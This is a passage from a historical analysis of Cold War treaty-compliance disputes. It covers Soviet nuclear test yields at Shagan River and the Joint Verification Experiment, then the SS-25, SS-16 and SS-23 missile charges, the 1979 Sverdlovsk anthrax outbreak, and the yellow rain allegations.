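Much of the disagreement was inside the government. Government-supported panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger bias correction, and officials increased it several times over about a decade. Outsiders could not check the result because the constants in the official formula were classified. Milo Nordyke led the treaty verification program at Livermore, a laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons. In February 1987 he told a Senate committee that the laboratory's statistical studies of Soviet tests had found that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit, and that the best estimate of this limit was consistent with 150 kilotons. This testimony is especially strong because a weapons laboratory had no obvious reason to excuse Soviet testing. Yet the government kept its 1987 finding against the Soviet Union after the tied interagency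 review that David Hafemeister described.

Lynn Sykes of Columbia University was the best-known academic critic of the charge. He had also been on the American team that negotiated the treaty, according to the biographical note in his *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (2000). Using a bias of 0.35, he and his colleagues estimated the six largest Shagan River explosions of 1976 to 1986 at 140 to 176 kilotons from P waves alone, with an average of 153. When they added surface waves for the two tests that had usable data, the average fell to 150.

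The Office of Technology Assessment found that, with a bias below 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same method put roughly as many American tests above it. Unless both countries were cheating at about the same rate, ordinary measurement scatter around the limit was the better explanation.

*Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site* reports that Soviet seismologists had meanwhile monitored American tests in Nevada continuously since 1960 from their station at Borovoye in Kazakhstan, 10,000 kilometers away.

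### The Joint Verification Experiment

In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that each country measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The measurements would calibrate the formula used to estimate yields from seismic data, for past tests as well as future ones. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned an argument that a government with violations to hide would never have made such an offer. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but that September Moscow also let American congressmen visit the Krasnoyarsk radar, which did violate a treaty.

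The Joint Verification Experiment in 1988 consisted of one explosion in Nevada and then one at Shagan River on September 14. The two governments agreed that each explosion would yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. Each side measured the other's explosion on site, both with seismometers and by a "hydrodynamic" method, which estimates yield from the speed of the shock wave in the nearby rock. They also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests at each site.

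The American version of the hydrodynamic method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole parallel to the one that held the bomb, typically about ten meters away. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable and shorted it progressively closer to the surface. Instruments above ground recorded how quickly the unshorted length shrank. Analysts could work out the yield from this because a larger explosion drives a faster shock wave. They had to know the distance between the bomb and the cable precisely, since near 150 kilotons an error of one meter would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

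Both governments kept the official results classified, but that October the *New York Times* reported that the American hydrodynamic measurement of the Soviet explosion gave 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, then used distant seismic records and calibration curves from before the experiment to estimate the yield at 113 kilotons. The agreement was close enough to support the larger bias correction, because a correction 0.1 smaller would have raised the P-wave estimate by about a third. However, the comparison covered only one explosion and relied on a newspaper report for the on-site figures.

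The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every test above 50 kilotons. It claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for the method, well below seismology's usual factor of two. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismometers could match that figure once the Soviet site had been calibrated, without foreign crews at every test. The negotiators eventually completed extensive verification protocols, and on September 25, 1990, the Senate unanimously consented to ratification, as van der Vink and Paine report.

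### Soviet yields published from 1989

In 1989 Bocharov and other Soviet scientists published yields for 96 underground explosions at the Semipalatinsk site. The list covered 1961 to 1972, so it could not show directly whether the Soviet Union had kept to a limit that took effect in 1976. But researchers could use it to test the formula for estimating yields from seismometer readings.

Ringdal (1989) compared the published yields with records from NORSAR, a seismometer array in Norway, and confirmed that Lg waves could give very accurate yield estimates. Lg waves travel through the crust, so the temperature of the mantle affects them much less than it affects P waves. Both the NORSAR records and the Soviet yields also showed that the P-wave bias differed between the northeast and southwest of Shagan River, so a single correction was too crude even for one test site.

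To check the yields that Soviet scientists had published, Sykes fitted a line without them, using explosions of announced yield in various parts of the world and correcting for local geology. The line closely predicted the Soviet figures. For two tests in late 1972 that the Soviet scientists put at 140 and 165 kilotons, his final estimates were 138 and 154.

If the Soviet authors had understated every yield by the same proportion, the pattern among the tests would have stayed intact, but the figures would have clashed with the 1988 on-site measurements. Instead, the three largest published yields and the 1988 result fell almost exactly on one line, with a scatter of about 0.02 magnitude units. Four points are not many, though they came from two sources. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) calibrated their estimates differently, using a 1965 Soviet test that blew open a crater, and Sykes's yields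 agreed with theirs to within about 15 percent.

Sykes used the better-supported formula to recalculate the yields of tests from the treaty period. Only five Shagan River tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had average estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170, and none exceeded it with high confidence. The one test that clearly exceeded 150 kilotons, at about 193, took place in July 1973, a year before the treaty existed. Many later tests clustered around 138 kilotons, and American tests showed a similar peak slightly below the limit. We would expect this pattern if both countries were designing their tests to stay under the limit.

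Estimates for individual tests remained less reliable than the overall pattern. In their 1988 calculations, Sykes and his colleagues estimated the explosion of October 27, 1984, at 140 kilotons; three years later, Sykes estimated it at 170. He acknowledged that his methods could not rule out breaches of the limit by 10 percent or less.

Later Soviet and Russian yield data vary in quality. *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site* (1992) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, obtained Soviet yields for more than 40 tests there from 1964 to 1990, and notes several discrepancies in them. Russia's official 1997 list gives yields for only some tests and omits their exact times and coordinates, according to *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*. For Semipalatinsk, however, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion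 Signals and Their Uses* (2020) found that newer, more careful magnitude estimates fit the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well.

The charge of a "likely violation" therefore looks wrong. Sykes found only five tests in twelve years that may have slightly exceeded 150 kilotons, a number well within the agreed allowance for slight, unintended breaches.

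## Missiles, judged from telemetry and declared inventories

During a flight test, a missile transmits data on its performance that its designers need. American listening posts intercepted these signals during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union could encrypt them. The INF Treaty relied much more on each side's declarations and on inspections, and inspectors never noticed a gap in the Soviet declaration.

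### Telemetry and the rule on encryption

A missile's telemetry consists of signals that carry data such as acceleration, motor pressure, the timing of stage separation and guidance system behavior. Treaty monitors used it mainly to estimate throw-weight, the weight that a missile's main stages can send toward a target, including the warheads and the device that releases them. SALT II limited throw-weight, which satellites cannot photograph.

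Analysts estimate throw-weight using the fact that mass equals force divided by acceleration. Suppose a missile's last stage pushes with a force of 60,000 newtons, and telemetry shows an acceleration of 40 meters per second squared just before the motor burns out. The mass at that moment is 60,000 ÷ 40, or 1,500 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 500 kilograms, the throw-weight is 1,000 kilograms. If the other side encrypts the pressure readings used to calculate the force, analysts have to estimate it in some other way. In this example, a 10 percent error in the force produces a 15 percent error in the throw-weight.

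An understanding attached to Article XV of SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry except where doing so "impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty. The negotiators allowed some encryption because some telemetry reveals how accurate a missile is, which SALT II did not limit and neither military wanted to disclose. But they did not list the measurements that had to stay readable, so Soviet officials could say that the encrypted channels had nothing to do with the treaty. To prove them wrong, the Americans would have had to say which measurements they were missing, and so reveal which ones they could still intercept.

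In a secret directive signed in December 1985, Reagan cited Soviet encryption during tests of a new missile, the SS-25, as an example of deliberately impeding verification. He also claimed "convincing evidence" from nearly three years of those tests that the missile was illegal. Both could be true, because encryption can make a measurement harder without making it impossible. But the more confident Washington was about the SS-25, the weaker its case that encryption had kept it from checking that missile. START, which the two countries signed in 1991, avoided the problem by banning encryption in flight tests, whatever its purpose, with a few exceptions, and by requiring each side to hand over its telemetry tapes.

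Soviet records show that American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of some Soviet missiles. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared American estimates with Soviet figures in Katayev's papers. The Americans knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed, but they thought the upgraded missiles of the late 1970s would typically miss by 220 to 280 meters. The Soviet military's figure, based on flight tests, was 350 to 400 meters. Team B, an alternative panel of analysts, had pushed American estimates of missile accuracy upward in 1976. Podvig does not blame encryption for the error.

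### The SS-25

SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union used its allowance for the SS-24, which carried ten warheads. When it also began testing the single-warhead SS-25 in 1983, it said this was a modernized SS-13, a missile from the 1960s.

The treaty defined a missile as new if it differed from every missile tested by May 1, 1979, in number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than five percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. The Soviet claim therefore required the SS-25's throw-weight to be within five percent of the SS-13's.

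In the data exchanged under START, Moscow declared throw-weights of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, an increase of 67 percent. Under SALT II's five percent limit, a modernized SS-13 could have had a throw-weight of at most 630 kilograms. START had its own rules for measuring throw-weight, so the comparison with SALT II is not exact, but no plausible difference in method would bring the increase within the limit.

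| | SS-13 | SS-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Throw-weight in the START data | 600 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Warhead | One, 0.8 megatons | One, 0.8 megatons |
| Typical miss distance | 1.8 km | 0.35 to 0.43 km |
| Basing | Silo | Road-mobile launcher |
| Number deployed in 1990 | 40 | 288 |

The last four rows come from Podvig's article and mostly from Katayev's papers. They suggest a different weapon, but the five-percent rule did not cover accuracy or basing. Mobility was not a violation either. Podvig points out in notes on another of Katayev's documents that SALT II's temporary ban on mobile intercontinental missiles would have expired at the end of 1981 even if the treaty had come into force.

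The American government had a second argument, which applied even if the Soviet description was correct. SALT II also banned testing an existing type of missile whose single warhead weighed less than half its throw-weight, because a missile with that much unused capacity could later carry more warheads. This was the modernization charge of 1984. It was the weaker of the two arguments because it rested on a single test.

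Podvig dates the start of work on the SS-25 to 1977 and on a multiple-warhead version of the SS-24 to 1979, the year the two countries signed SALT II. The Soviet Union therefore accepted a limit of one new missile while it was developing two. Its name for the SS-25, RT-2PM, presented the missile as a variant of the SS-13, which it called the RT-2P. We do not know whether anyone had planned this relabeling in 1979, but officials must have foreseen the difficulty.

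By the time the START figures appeared, Washington had stopped making the charge in its annual reports. Reagan (1987) wrote in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the President* that the United States had "put the SALT I Interim Agreement and the SALT II Treaty behind us" and would no longer report on them. The executive branch repeated the charge in March 1993, in a review of past violations that it sent to Congress. Hafemeister called the review "poor scholarship" but lists the SS-25 and the Krasnoyarsk radar as the review's most clear-cut cases.

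By 1983 SALT II was only a political commitment, and the violation was less threatening than it sounded at the time. A Soviet note on mobile missiles, which Podvig translated and dates to about 1990, describes them as weapons for retaliating after absorbing an attack. It estimates that the surviving missiles could hit up to 80 targets in the United States.

### The SS-16

The SS-16 was an earlier attempt at a mobile intercontinental missile. SALT II forbade the Soviet Union to produce, test or deploy it, partly because it shared its first two stages with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not cover. A stock of SS-20s might therefore have concealed parts for an intercontinental force.

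The United States charged that the Soviet Union had probably kept SS-16s at Plesetsk, a missile test range in the far north. The directive of December 1985 still described the evidence as somewhat ambiguous.

Katayev's papers contradict the charge. Podvig's table, drawn from them, lists the SS-16 as a system the Soviet Union never deployed. In the mid-1970s Soviet planners wanted about 260 of the missiles by 1985, but they found the design unsatisfactory and gave it up in the SALT II negotiations. According to some Russian histories of the missile forces, however, regiments equipped with the SS-16 went on duty at Plesetsk in 1976.

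These accounts conflict, possibly because missiles kept at a test range were left out of official counts of the operational force. Podvig's table gives 1976 as the missile's year of service, but in the parentheses he uses for systems that were never deployed. Even if there were SS-16s at Plesetsk in 1976, that was three years before SALT II, and the American charge depended on whether they were still there after the treaty. "Probable" was a defensible word for the charge in 1984, and the evidence still does not justify a stronger one.

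### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23s under the INF Treaty, which classed them as shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometers). By late 1989 it had destroyed all 239 in front of American inspectors.

On March 7, 1990, East Germany acknowledged that it had 24 more missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (1990) described a complete unit, with four launchers, four transport vehicles and repair facilities, which the new government had started to scrap in February. American satellites found a launcher and a transporter only after a German newspaper had reported the missiles the week before. The United States asked the other Warsaw Pact governments whether they had any of the missiles.

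Czechoslovakia confirmed that it had SS-23s, but the first reports overstated the number. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990), American officials understood that Prague had 72 missiles, for a total of 96 with East Germany's. The later and better-supported total is 72, with 24 each in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Both the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) and the Senate report that Hafemeister quotes give that total. Moscow had declared another 239, so its list left out nearly a quarter of the known SS-23s.

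The Arms Control Association dates the transfers to about two years before the treaty was signed in December 1987, which fits the history of Soviet deployments. Wentker's *The German Democratic Republic, Gorbachev, and the INF Treaty* describes Moscow's decision in 1983 to deploy SS-12s and SS-23s in East Germany. Soviet units took SS-23s there and to Czechoslovakia over the next two years, and at some point in that period the allied armies received missiles of their own.

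American inspectors had been working in two of the three countries, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Both had agreed to inspections on their territory, according to the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* to the Senate. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union declared 107 SS-12s and SS-23s at six of its bases in East Germany and 39 at one base in Czechoslovakia. Inspectors visited those bases and found what they expected from the declaration, but they had no right to search an East German army depot.

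A declaration can be correct without being complete. Inspectors can check that it is correct by visiting the listed sites and counting what is there, but those visits cannot show that nothing exists elsewhere. The INF inspections were good at checking correctness. They led to corrections of errors in the Soviet data, and two SS-12s that should have been gone turned up at Saryozek, a declared base in Kazakhstan. The opening round of inspections took place while 72 missiles were in undeclared depots, yet Richter reports that it generally confirmed the declared data and increased trust between the two sides.

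Satellites were supposed to find any missiles left out of the declared inventory, but they missed the SS-23s. The Los Angeles Times judged that the missiles might have stayed hidden indefinitely if the old East European governments had not fallen. Henry Hyde (1990), a Republican congressman, argued in *The SS-23 Issue* that inspections under START would make up for only a small part of the information that American intelligence was losing.

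### Breach or bad faith

Whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty depended largely on the word "its". Each party had to eliminate "its" missiles, and East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria were not parties. Moscow argued that it had given or sold these missiles to its allies before signing the treaty, and so did not have to destroy or even mention them. The American government reasoned that a transfer after signature would have been unlawful, because a party that had to destroy all its missiles and could not build more could not lawfully give any away. But American officials thought the Soviet account of the timing was probably true. Ronald Lehman, the director of the arms control agency, told a Senate committee, "I can't say they are illegal."

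Moscow's conduct in the negotiations made its silence look much worse. West Germany owned Pershing 1 missiles whose nuclear warheads stayed in American custody. The Soviet Union had insisted that these missiles be eliminated, although West Germany was not a party to the treaty either. Chancellor Helmut Kohl broke the deadlock by promising to destroy them unilaterally. Soviet negotiators had spent months complaining about these missiles without mentioning that three Soviet allies had the same sort of weapon.

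The Americans had helped to create the gap. Richter writes that Moscow wanted a multilateral treaty that would bind West Germany, while Washington insisted on a bilateral one. According to the Senate report, the United States had not asked about Soviet arrangements with allies, partly because it did not want to discuss the Pershings. If it had asked directly, the Soviets could have admitted to the arrangements or lied, and a lie would have been much easier to condemn in 1990.

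Some American officials thought at first that the missiles had been "lost" in the bookkeeping. Others suspected that the Soviet military had kept them as a hedge. Given the argument over the Pershings, an innocent oversight is hard to believe of anyone in Moscow who knew about the transfers, though the Soviet diplomats may not have known.

In September 1991 the arms control agency gave Congress a more detailed finding. It said that the Soviet Union and its allies had understandings that amounted to "an undisclosed program of cooperation", and it confirmed an earlier finding that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. The treaty's elimination protocol required a superpower to destroy re-entry vehicles, the front ends that carry the warheads, when it withdrew them from a cooperative program with an ally. The agency found that the Soviet Union had probably committed a narrow violation by failing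 to destroy them as required.

The available evidence suggests that handing over the missiles did not break the treaty, but that hiding them while demanding the destruction of West Germany's was bad faith. The finding on re-entry vehicles is more doubtful, because it depends on treating the Soviet arrangements as equivalent to the American program with West Germany. East Germany said its missiles had only non-nuclear warheads, but the United States later made it a priority to destroy the connecting sections that would have let such missiles carry nuclear ones.

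Getting rid of the missiles took twelve years. Germany destroyed the last of East Germany's in November 1991 and the Czech Republic finished in 1996, but Slovakia kept some until 2000 and Bulgaria until October 2002, more than a year after the INF inspections had ended. Ford counts the episode among the early INF problems that were eventually resolved, unlike the dispute over the Russian cruise missile that led the United States to leave the treaty in 2019.

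### How declarations leave things out

A dispute over conventional weapons followed within months. In November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Before the signing, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of these weapons east of the Urals. This was legal because the treaty limited only what was inside the zone, but it saved a great deal of equipment from destruction. Moscow also reassigned three army divisions to the navy's coastal defense forces and claimed their weapons were exempt because the talks had excluded naval forces. The other signatories rejected this because the treaty counted these weapons on land whichever service held them. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to reductions to offset the disputed weapons and made a political promise to destroy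 or convert some of the weapons beyond the Urals.

The claim about the coastal divisions was a bad reading of the treaty. The movement across the Urals and the early transfer of the SS-23s were harder to challenge because neither required a false entry in a declaration. A government that wants to leave weapons out can change their owner or location before the count, then report the rest accurately.

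Requiring a history of the weapons as well as a current inventory would make such transfers harder to hide. The first INF declarations described what each side had on November 1, 1987. If the treaty had also required an account of every SS-23 ever built, Moscow would have had to disclose the transfers or explain why 72 missiles were missing from its figures. American inspectors went to the factory in Petropavlovsk, Kazakhstan, in July 1988, but their job was to confirm that it had stopped making SS-23s. Soviet officials could have falsified production records too, but they would have had to keep those records consistent with everything else they had declared.

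## Anthrax at Sverdlovsk and yellow rain, judged from victims and samples

Two of the American charges concerned substances that satellites could not detect and that no treaty required anyone to declare. The evidence came from the sick, the dead and small samples that often passed through many hands. In December 1983 the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament's *Soviet Compliance with Arms Control Commitments* accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC by running a biological weapons facility at Sverdlovsk and by supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Asia. Outside scientists disputed each charge, and some disputed both. The Sverdlovsk charge turned out to be essentially right, while the toxin charge has lost nearly all its support.

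### The outbreak and the contaminated-meat story

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of livestock, that people can catch through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. The route mattered because infected meat would mean an ordinary outbreak, whereas inhaled spores would point to Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the south of the city.

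In October 1979, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, without details. By January 1980, the émigré press had named the right city and month and reported an explosion and about a thousand deaths. When the US embassy asked for an explanation that March, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from sick animals, sold in violation of veterinary rules.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) contains the declassified American files on Sverdlovsk. In its first report, in October 1979, the CIA cited an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths but judged the evidence insufficient. Analysts then reviewed satellite images and radio intercepts from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that Defense Minister Ustinov had visited the city. Most of the human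 sources passed on what Soviet doctors had told them. A cable from July 1980, for example, relayed what two dentists had heard from doctor friends in Sverdlovsk.

In March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, concluded that the evidence "points strongly to an illegal store of biological agents". It reasoned that so many infections required a larger release than medical research could explain. It also had a very good clue, since many of the victims worked at a ceramics factory near the military site.

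Some of the other evidence was wrong. In a memorandum, the CIA gave weight to reports that the Soviet government had relied almost entirely on military forces to handle the outbreak. Researchers in the city later found that the military took little or no part in the public health response. Unofficial estimates of the death toll ran as high as 2,000.

### Why some scientists found the Soviet account plausible

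Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, reviewed the intelligence in 1980 as a government consultant. American analysts believed that inhaled anthrax developed within days, so to explain deaths weeks later they supposed that some victims had eaten meat from cattle infected by the cloud. The sources described no intestinal anthrax, which made Meselson doubt how much they knew. An American professor who had been living in the city also reported seeing nothing unusual.

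The Soviet account became much more detailed under Gorbachev. Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak met Meselson in Moscow in 1986, and three came to the United States in April 1988. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. They blamed a 29-ton batch of bone meal, sold as animal feed by a plant that kept no record of its sterilization times. They also said the ceramics factory had sold its workers meat from an infected carcass. One physician showed autopsy photographs of bleeding lesions across the victims' intestines.

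Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called the Soviet explanation "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. The Sverdlovsk region had recorded 35 animal outbreaks between 1956 and 1968, and a 1927 outbreak in Yaroslavl, which physicians attributed to sausage, had killed 27 people. Symptoms alone could not show whether a patient had eaten the bacteria or inhaled them. Meselson wanted further study, but in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The Federation of American Scientists, which published his article, described the evidence for both the Sverdlovsk and yellow rain charges as "largely discredited".

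In 1988 it was reasonable to call the Soviet story possible, but harder to justify preferring it. Nearly all the support came from physicians who worked for the accused government and had chosen what to show, and no outside scientist had investigated in the city. According to documents published by Hoffman (2010), Soviet leaders were debating the cover-up of the weapons program in the last years of the Cold War.

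### Mapping the victims

Meselson kept asking to visit, and in June 1992 he brought a team to the city, which had returned to its old name of Ekaterinburg. Local officials told the team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. The most important was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews covering 43 of the people on the list and nine survivors. The team also collected hospital lists, pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies and names from the cemetery.

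Because the list of the dead came from the KGB, the team checked it against graves and autopsy notes. All 61 legible markers in the part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims bore names on the list, as did all but one of the autopsy notes. The team dropped three names because re-examined tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. That left 66 deaths, which with 11 survivors made 77 cases.

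The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these patients. Most had lived and worked in the south of the city, but nine had neither lived nor worked there. Five of the nine had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. The classes began at 8:30 a.m. on Monday, April 2, and the men went home each evening. If they inhaled the spores at the base, it must have been during the day, on or after that Monday. The first recorded illness began on April 4.

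The researchers then mapped where each of the 66 had probably spent their days that week. They placed most workers at their workplaces, reservists at the base, and pensioners, night workers and people on vacation at home. Fifty-seven fell within a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern city limit. Three more worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip, and the team moved them to their homes, bringing the total to 60. Moving them was a little generous, but 57 of 66 is convincing without it.

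Weather records from the city's airport supplied the date, April 2. The wind blew along the strip from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. that day, and on no other day between the first reserve class and the first illness. For the rest of April, fewer than 2 percent of the weather reports showed wind from that direction. Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. In one of them, Abramovo, the first confirmed losses were two sheep on April 5.

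A few documents mention a sheep slaughtered on March 28 and another that died on April 3, but the team found no documented diagnosis of anthrax in either. A case in March would be a problem for the airborne explanation, since a cloud on April 2 could not have caused it. But an isolated earlier case would not have been surprising in a region where anthrax was endemic, and it could not explain why the human cases lay along the path of the wind. Contaminated meat would have infected people wherever they bought and ate it.

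The autopsies also suggested that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, summarizes a re-examination of organs and tissue from 42 victims. All 42 had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, as pathologists would expect if the infection began in the lungs, but only nine had it in the nodes of the digestive tract. Thirty-nine had intestinal lesions, so the photographs shown in 1988 were probably genuine. But the pathologists argued that most or all of these lesions had formed after bacteria spread from the chest through the blood. They acknowledged having no good study of confirmed intestinal anthrax for comparison, which makes the independent evidence from the map especially valuable.

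The findings also explained the late deaths. If everyone inhaled the spores on April 2, the last fatal case began 43 days later. Animal experiments in the 1950s had shown that such delays were possible, but neither side in the dispute had given this enough weight. The American theory therefore did not require a second wave of infections from meat.

### What Yeltsin admitted and what remained open

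Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President Bush privately that the outbreak had resulted from an accident at a Soviet biological warfare installation. That May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. His account was secondhand and gave few details, and by September the head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament was publicly doubting that the facility was responsible. The map and autopsies were therefore stronger evidence than Yeltsin's statements.

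The victims and samples could show where the spores came from, but not why the facility had them. Officers at Compound 19 said they had been developing a vaccine, which would have been lawful if they kept only small quantities. The amount released might have helped settle whether that was true. The 1994 study estimated it at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, while the DIA had put it at up to 10 kilograms. William Patrick, a veteran of the American biological weapons program, later said that he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented the lower figure.

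Both estimates were uncertain. The low one depended on how likely a very small dose is to infect someone, and the experimental data disagreed so much that the study's results differed by a factor of 150. The stronger evidence about the purpose of the work came from insiders. Alibek, who had helped run Biopreparat, said Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline the leak happened because workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

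The absence of any inhalation case below the age of 24 remains unexplained. The government's own compensation list includes five people who lived in Compound 19, which contradicts an objection raised in 1998 by Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the Russian Defense Ministry, that nobody on the military base had fallen ill.

### The yellow rain charge

On September 13, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had "physical evidence" of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The toxins were trichothecenes, poisons made by certain molds. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had supplied them to Laotian and Vietnamese forces. The State Department said aircraft usually sprayed them as a yellow substance that "fell like rain" on villages of the Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands, and that thousands had died. The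 administration made a similar charge about Afghanistan.

At the time of the speech, the only physical evidence was a single test on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, traced the sample's history through declassified documents. Khmer Rouge soldiers had reportedly fallen ill in the area but had seen no spraying or chemical shells. An American embassy doctor attributed their illness to malaria or other natural disease, and possibly battle fatigue. The sample came with a note that it had mold on it, an obvious alternative source of the toxins. Army intelligence staff considered it "ill-advised" to publicize the result without a second test. Meanwhile, Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, was advising Haig to keep the result from the press until they could get "the maximum impact from this issue".

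The Minnesota laboratory that had tested the leaf reported toxins in four more environmental samples, and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. A laboratory at Rutgers University in New Jersey found them in a yellow powder from Laos. By early 1983 refugees had also handed in dozens of samples of yellow spots and powder.

### Controls and second laboratories

Finding a natural poison near an alleged attack means little unless investigators know how often it appears where there was no attack. They learn this from control samples, which should resemble the suspect samples in everything except the alleged attack. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues (1983), in *Origin of Yellow Rain*, counted 16 American environmental controls. All were negative, but they were a poor match for the suspect samples because at least nine came from a different season than the samples with toxins.

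There were also too few control samples. Six of the 67 samples from alleged attack sites, or about 9 percent, had tested positive. If 9 percent of samples from anywhere in the countryside naturally contained the toxins, there would still be about a 22 percent chance (0.91^16) that all 16 controls would test negative. The negative controls were therefore weak evidence that the attack sites were different.

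The blood tests had a similar flaw. The nine controls were apparently healthy, while at least 10 of the 20 alleged victims who tested positive had been ill around the time of sampling. Nobody had matched the groups for diet. If moldy food had made people ill, comparing sick refugees with healthy controls could have produced the same result without any attack.

The timing of the blood samples was another problem. Most of the positive samples were taken one to ten weeks after the alleged attacks, but animal studies suggested that half the toxin disappears from the blood within a few hours. With a half-life of six hours, the toxin would halve 28 times in a week, leaving less than one part in 200 million. Any toxin in those samples must have come from a later exposure.

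Canadian investigators later ran a better control by testing the blood of 270 people in Thailand. Five had measurable levels of the toxins, although none had claimed exposure or been near an alleged attack. In 1987 British scientists reported finding the toxins in Thai food crops, though Haig had said they were not native to the region.

Other laboratories could not reproduce the original results. The US Army's chemical laboratory spent about a year developing a reliable method, then tested more than 80 samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. These samples included part of a yellow powder in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported relatively large amounts. Porton Down, the British defense laboratory, also received some of that powder, and found no trichothecenes in about 50 environmental samples and 20 samples of blood and urine. French and Swedish defense laboratories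 had no positive results either. Uneven mixing might explain why laboratories disagreed about one powder, but not so many negative results.

It is still unclear why the first tests were positive. The toxins occur naturally in the region, but if they were common on vegetation, the government laboratories should have found some. The positive results could have come from laboratory error, occasional mold or both.

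### Pollen and bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put a sample of yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and found that it was almost entirely pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined more than 50 samples and found the same in all of them. American officials suggested that the Soviet Union had added the pollen as a carrier for the toxins. When a reporter asked why every sample contained pollen, one official said he had "no idea how the Soviets produce this stuff".

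Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, proposed in 1983 that the spots were the feces of wild honeybees. The pollen grains in them were empty husks, as they are after bees digest them, and came from plants native to Southeast Asia. Ashton and colleagues found that spots from one Asian honeybee species averaged 3.3 millimeters across, and those from an alleged attack in Laos averaged 3.2. Distillations points out that if the spots were a weapon, the Soviet Union would have had to import tons of digested pollen from Southeast Asia and then send it back.

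The theory's one gap was that nobody had seen Asian honeybees produce anything like a shower of feces. In March 1984 Meselson and Seeley were caught in one in Thailand. According to the newspaper report *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, it lasted five minutes and left about 200 spots per square meter. The bees were flying too high for people on the ground to notice. Chinese scientists had already traced a "yellow rain" in Jiangsu province to bees in 1976, after some villagers took it for poison.

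### The refugees' testimony

The Hmong who handed in bee feces may have been honestly mistaken. Most refugees and Thai villagers did not recognize the spots as bee feces, and some Hmong identified them as chemical weapons. But the early interviewers had mostly picked people who said they had witnessed attacks, and the interpreters generally knew what the interviewers were looking for. The interviewers also failed to separate what people had seen from what they had heard from others.

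A joint team from the Defense and State Departments worked in Thailand from late 1983 to 1985 and re-interviewed some of the witnesses. One man who had earlier described an attack he saw "with his own eyes" told the team that he had heard about it from others. A former resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain near which most of the alleged attacks in Laos took place, said he had seen none. Only five of 217 interviews collected by 1984 included the combination of symptoms that Haig's report had presented as typical. The team received reports of at least a dozen new attacks but could not confirm any of them.

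### The defense of the charge

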